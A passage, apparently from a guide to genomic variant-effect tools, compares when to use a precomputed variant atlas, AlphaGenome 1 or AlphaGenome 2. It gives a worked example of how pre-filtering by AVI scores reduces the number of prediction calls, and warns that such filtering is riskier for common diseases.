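| Rank thousands of single-letter variants from a patient with an unexplained disease | Atlas | The scores already exist and include damage to proteins |
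| Group rare variants across a large cohort | Atlas | Live predictions would take too long |
| Score an insertion or deletion in every tissue | AlphaGenome 1 | The Atlas leaves these out, and one call covers all tissues |
| Train the model further, or keep data on a local computer | AlphaGenome 1 | Its weights are available |
| Compare a variant's effect in closely related cells | AlphaGenome 2 | It distinguishes them better |
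| Predict for a new cell state, or predict DNA methylation | AlphaGenome 2 | The first model can do neither without further training |

AlphaGenome 1 is also the choice for repeating its published results, for PRO-cap, and for ready-made quantile scores.

Many projects will use more than one of these tools. A group with 1,000 candidate variants would need 300,000 calls to run them all through AlphaGenome 2 in 300 cell types. If it instead ran only the 20 variants with the highest AVI scores in five relevant cell types, it would need 100 calls.

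That shortcut suits rare diseases, in which the causal variant often does serious damage, but it is riskier for common diseases. A variant that changes one gene in activated T cells may do so little harm elsewhere that its AVI score is low, and AlphaGenome 1 may have missed its effect. The filter could therefore discard the kind of variant that AlphaGenome 2 is better at finding. When fine-mapping leaves only a few candidates, it is safer to skip the filter and run them all through AlphaGenome 2.
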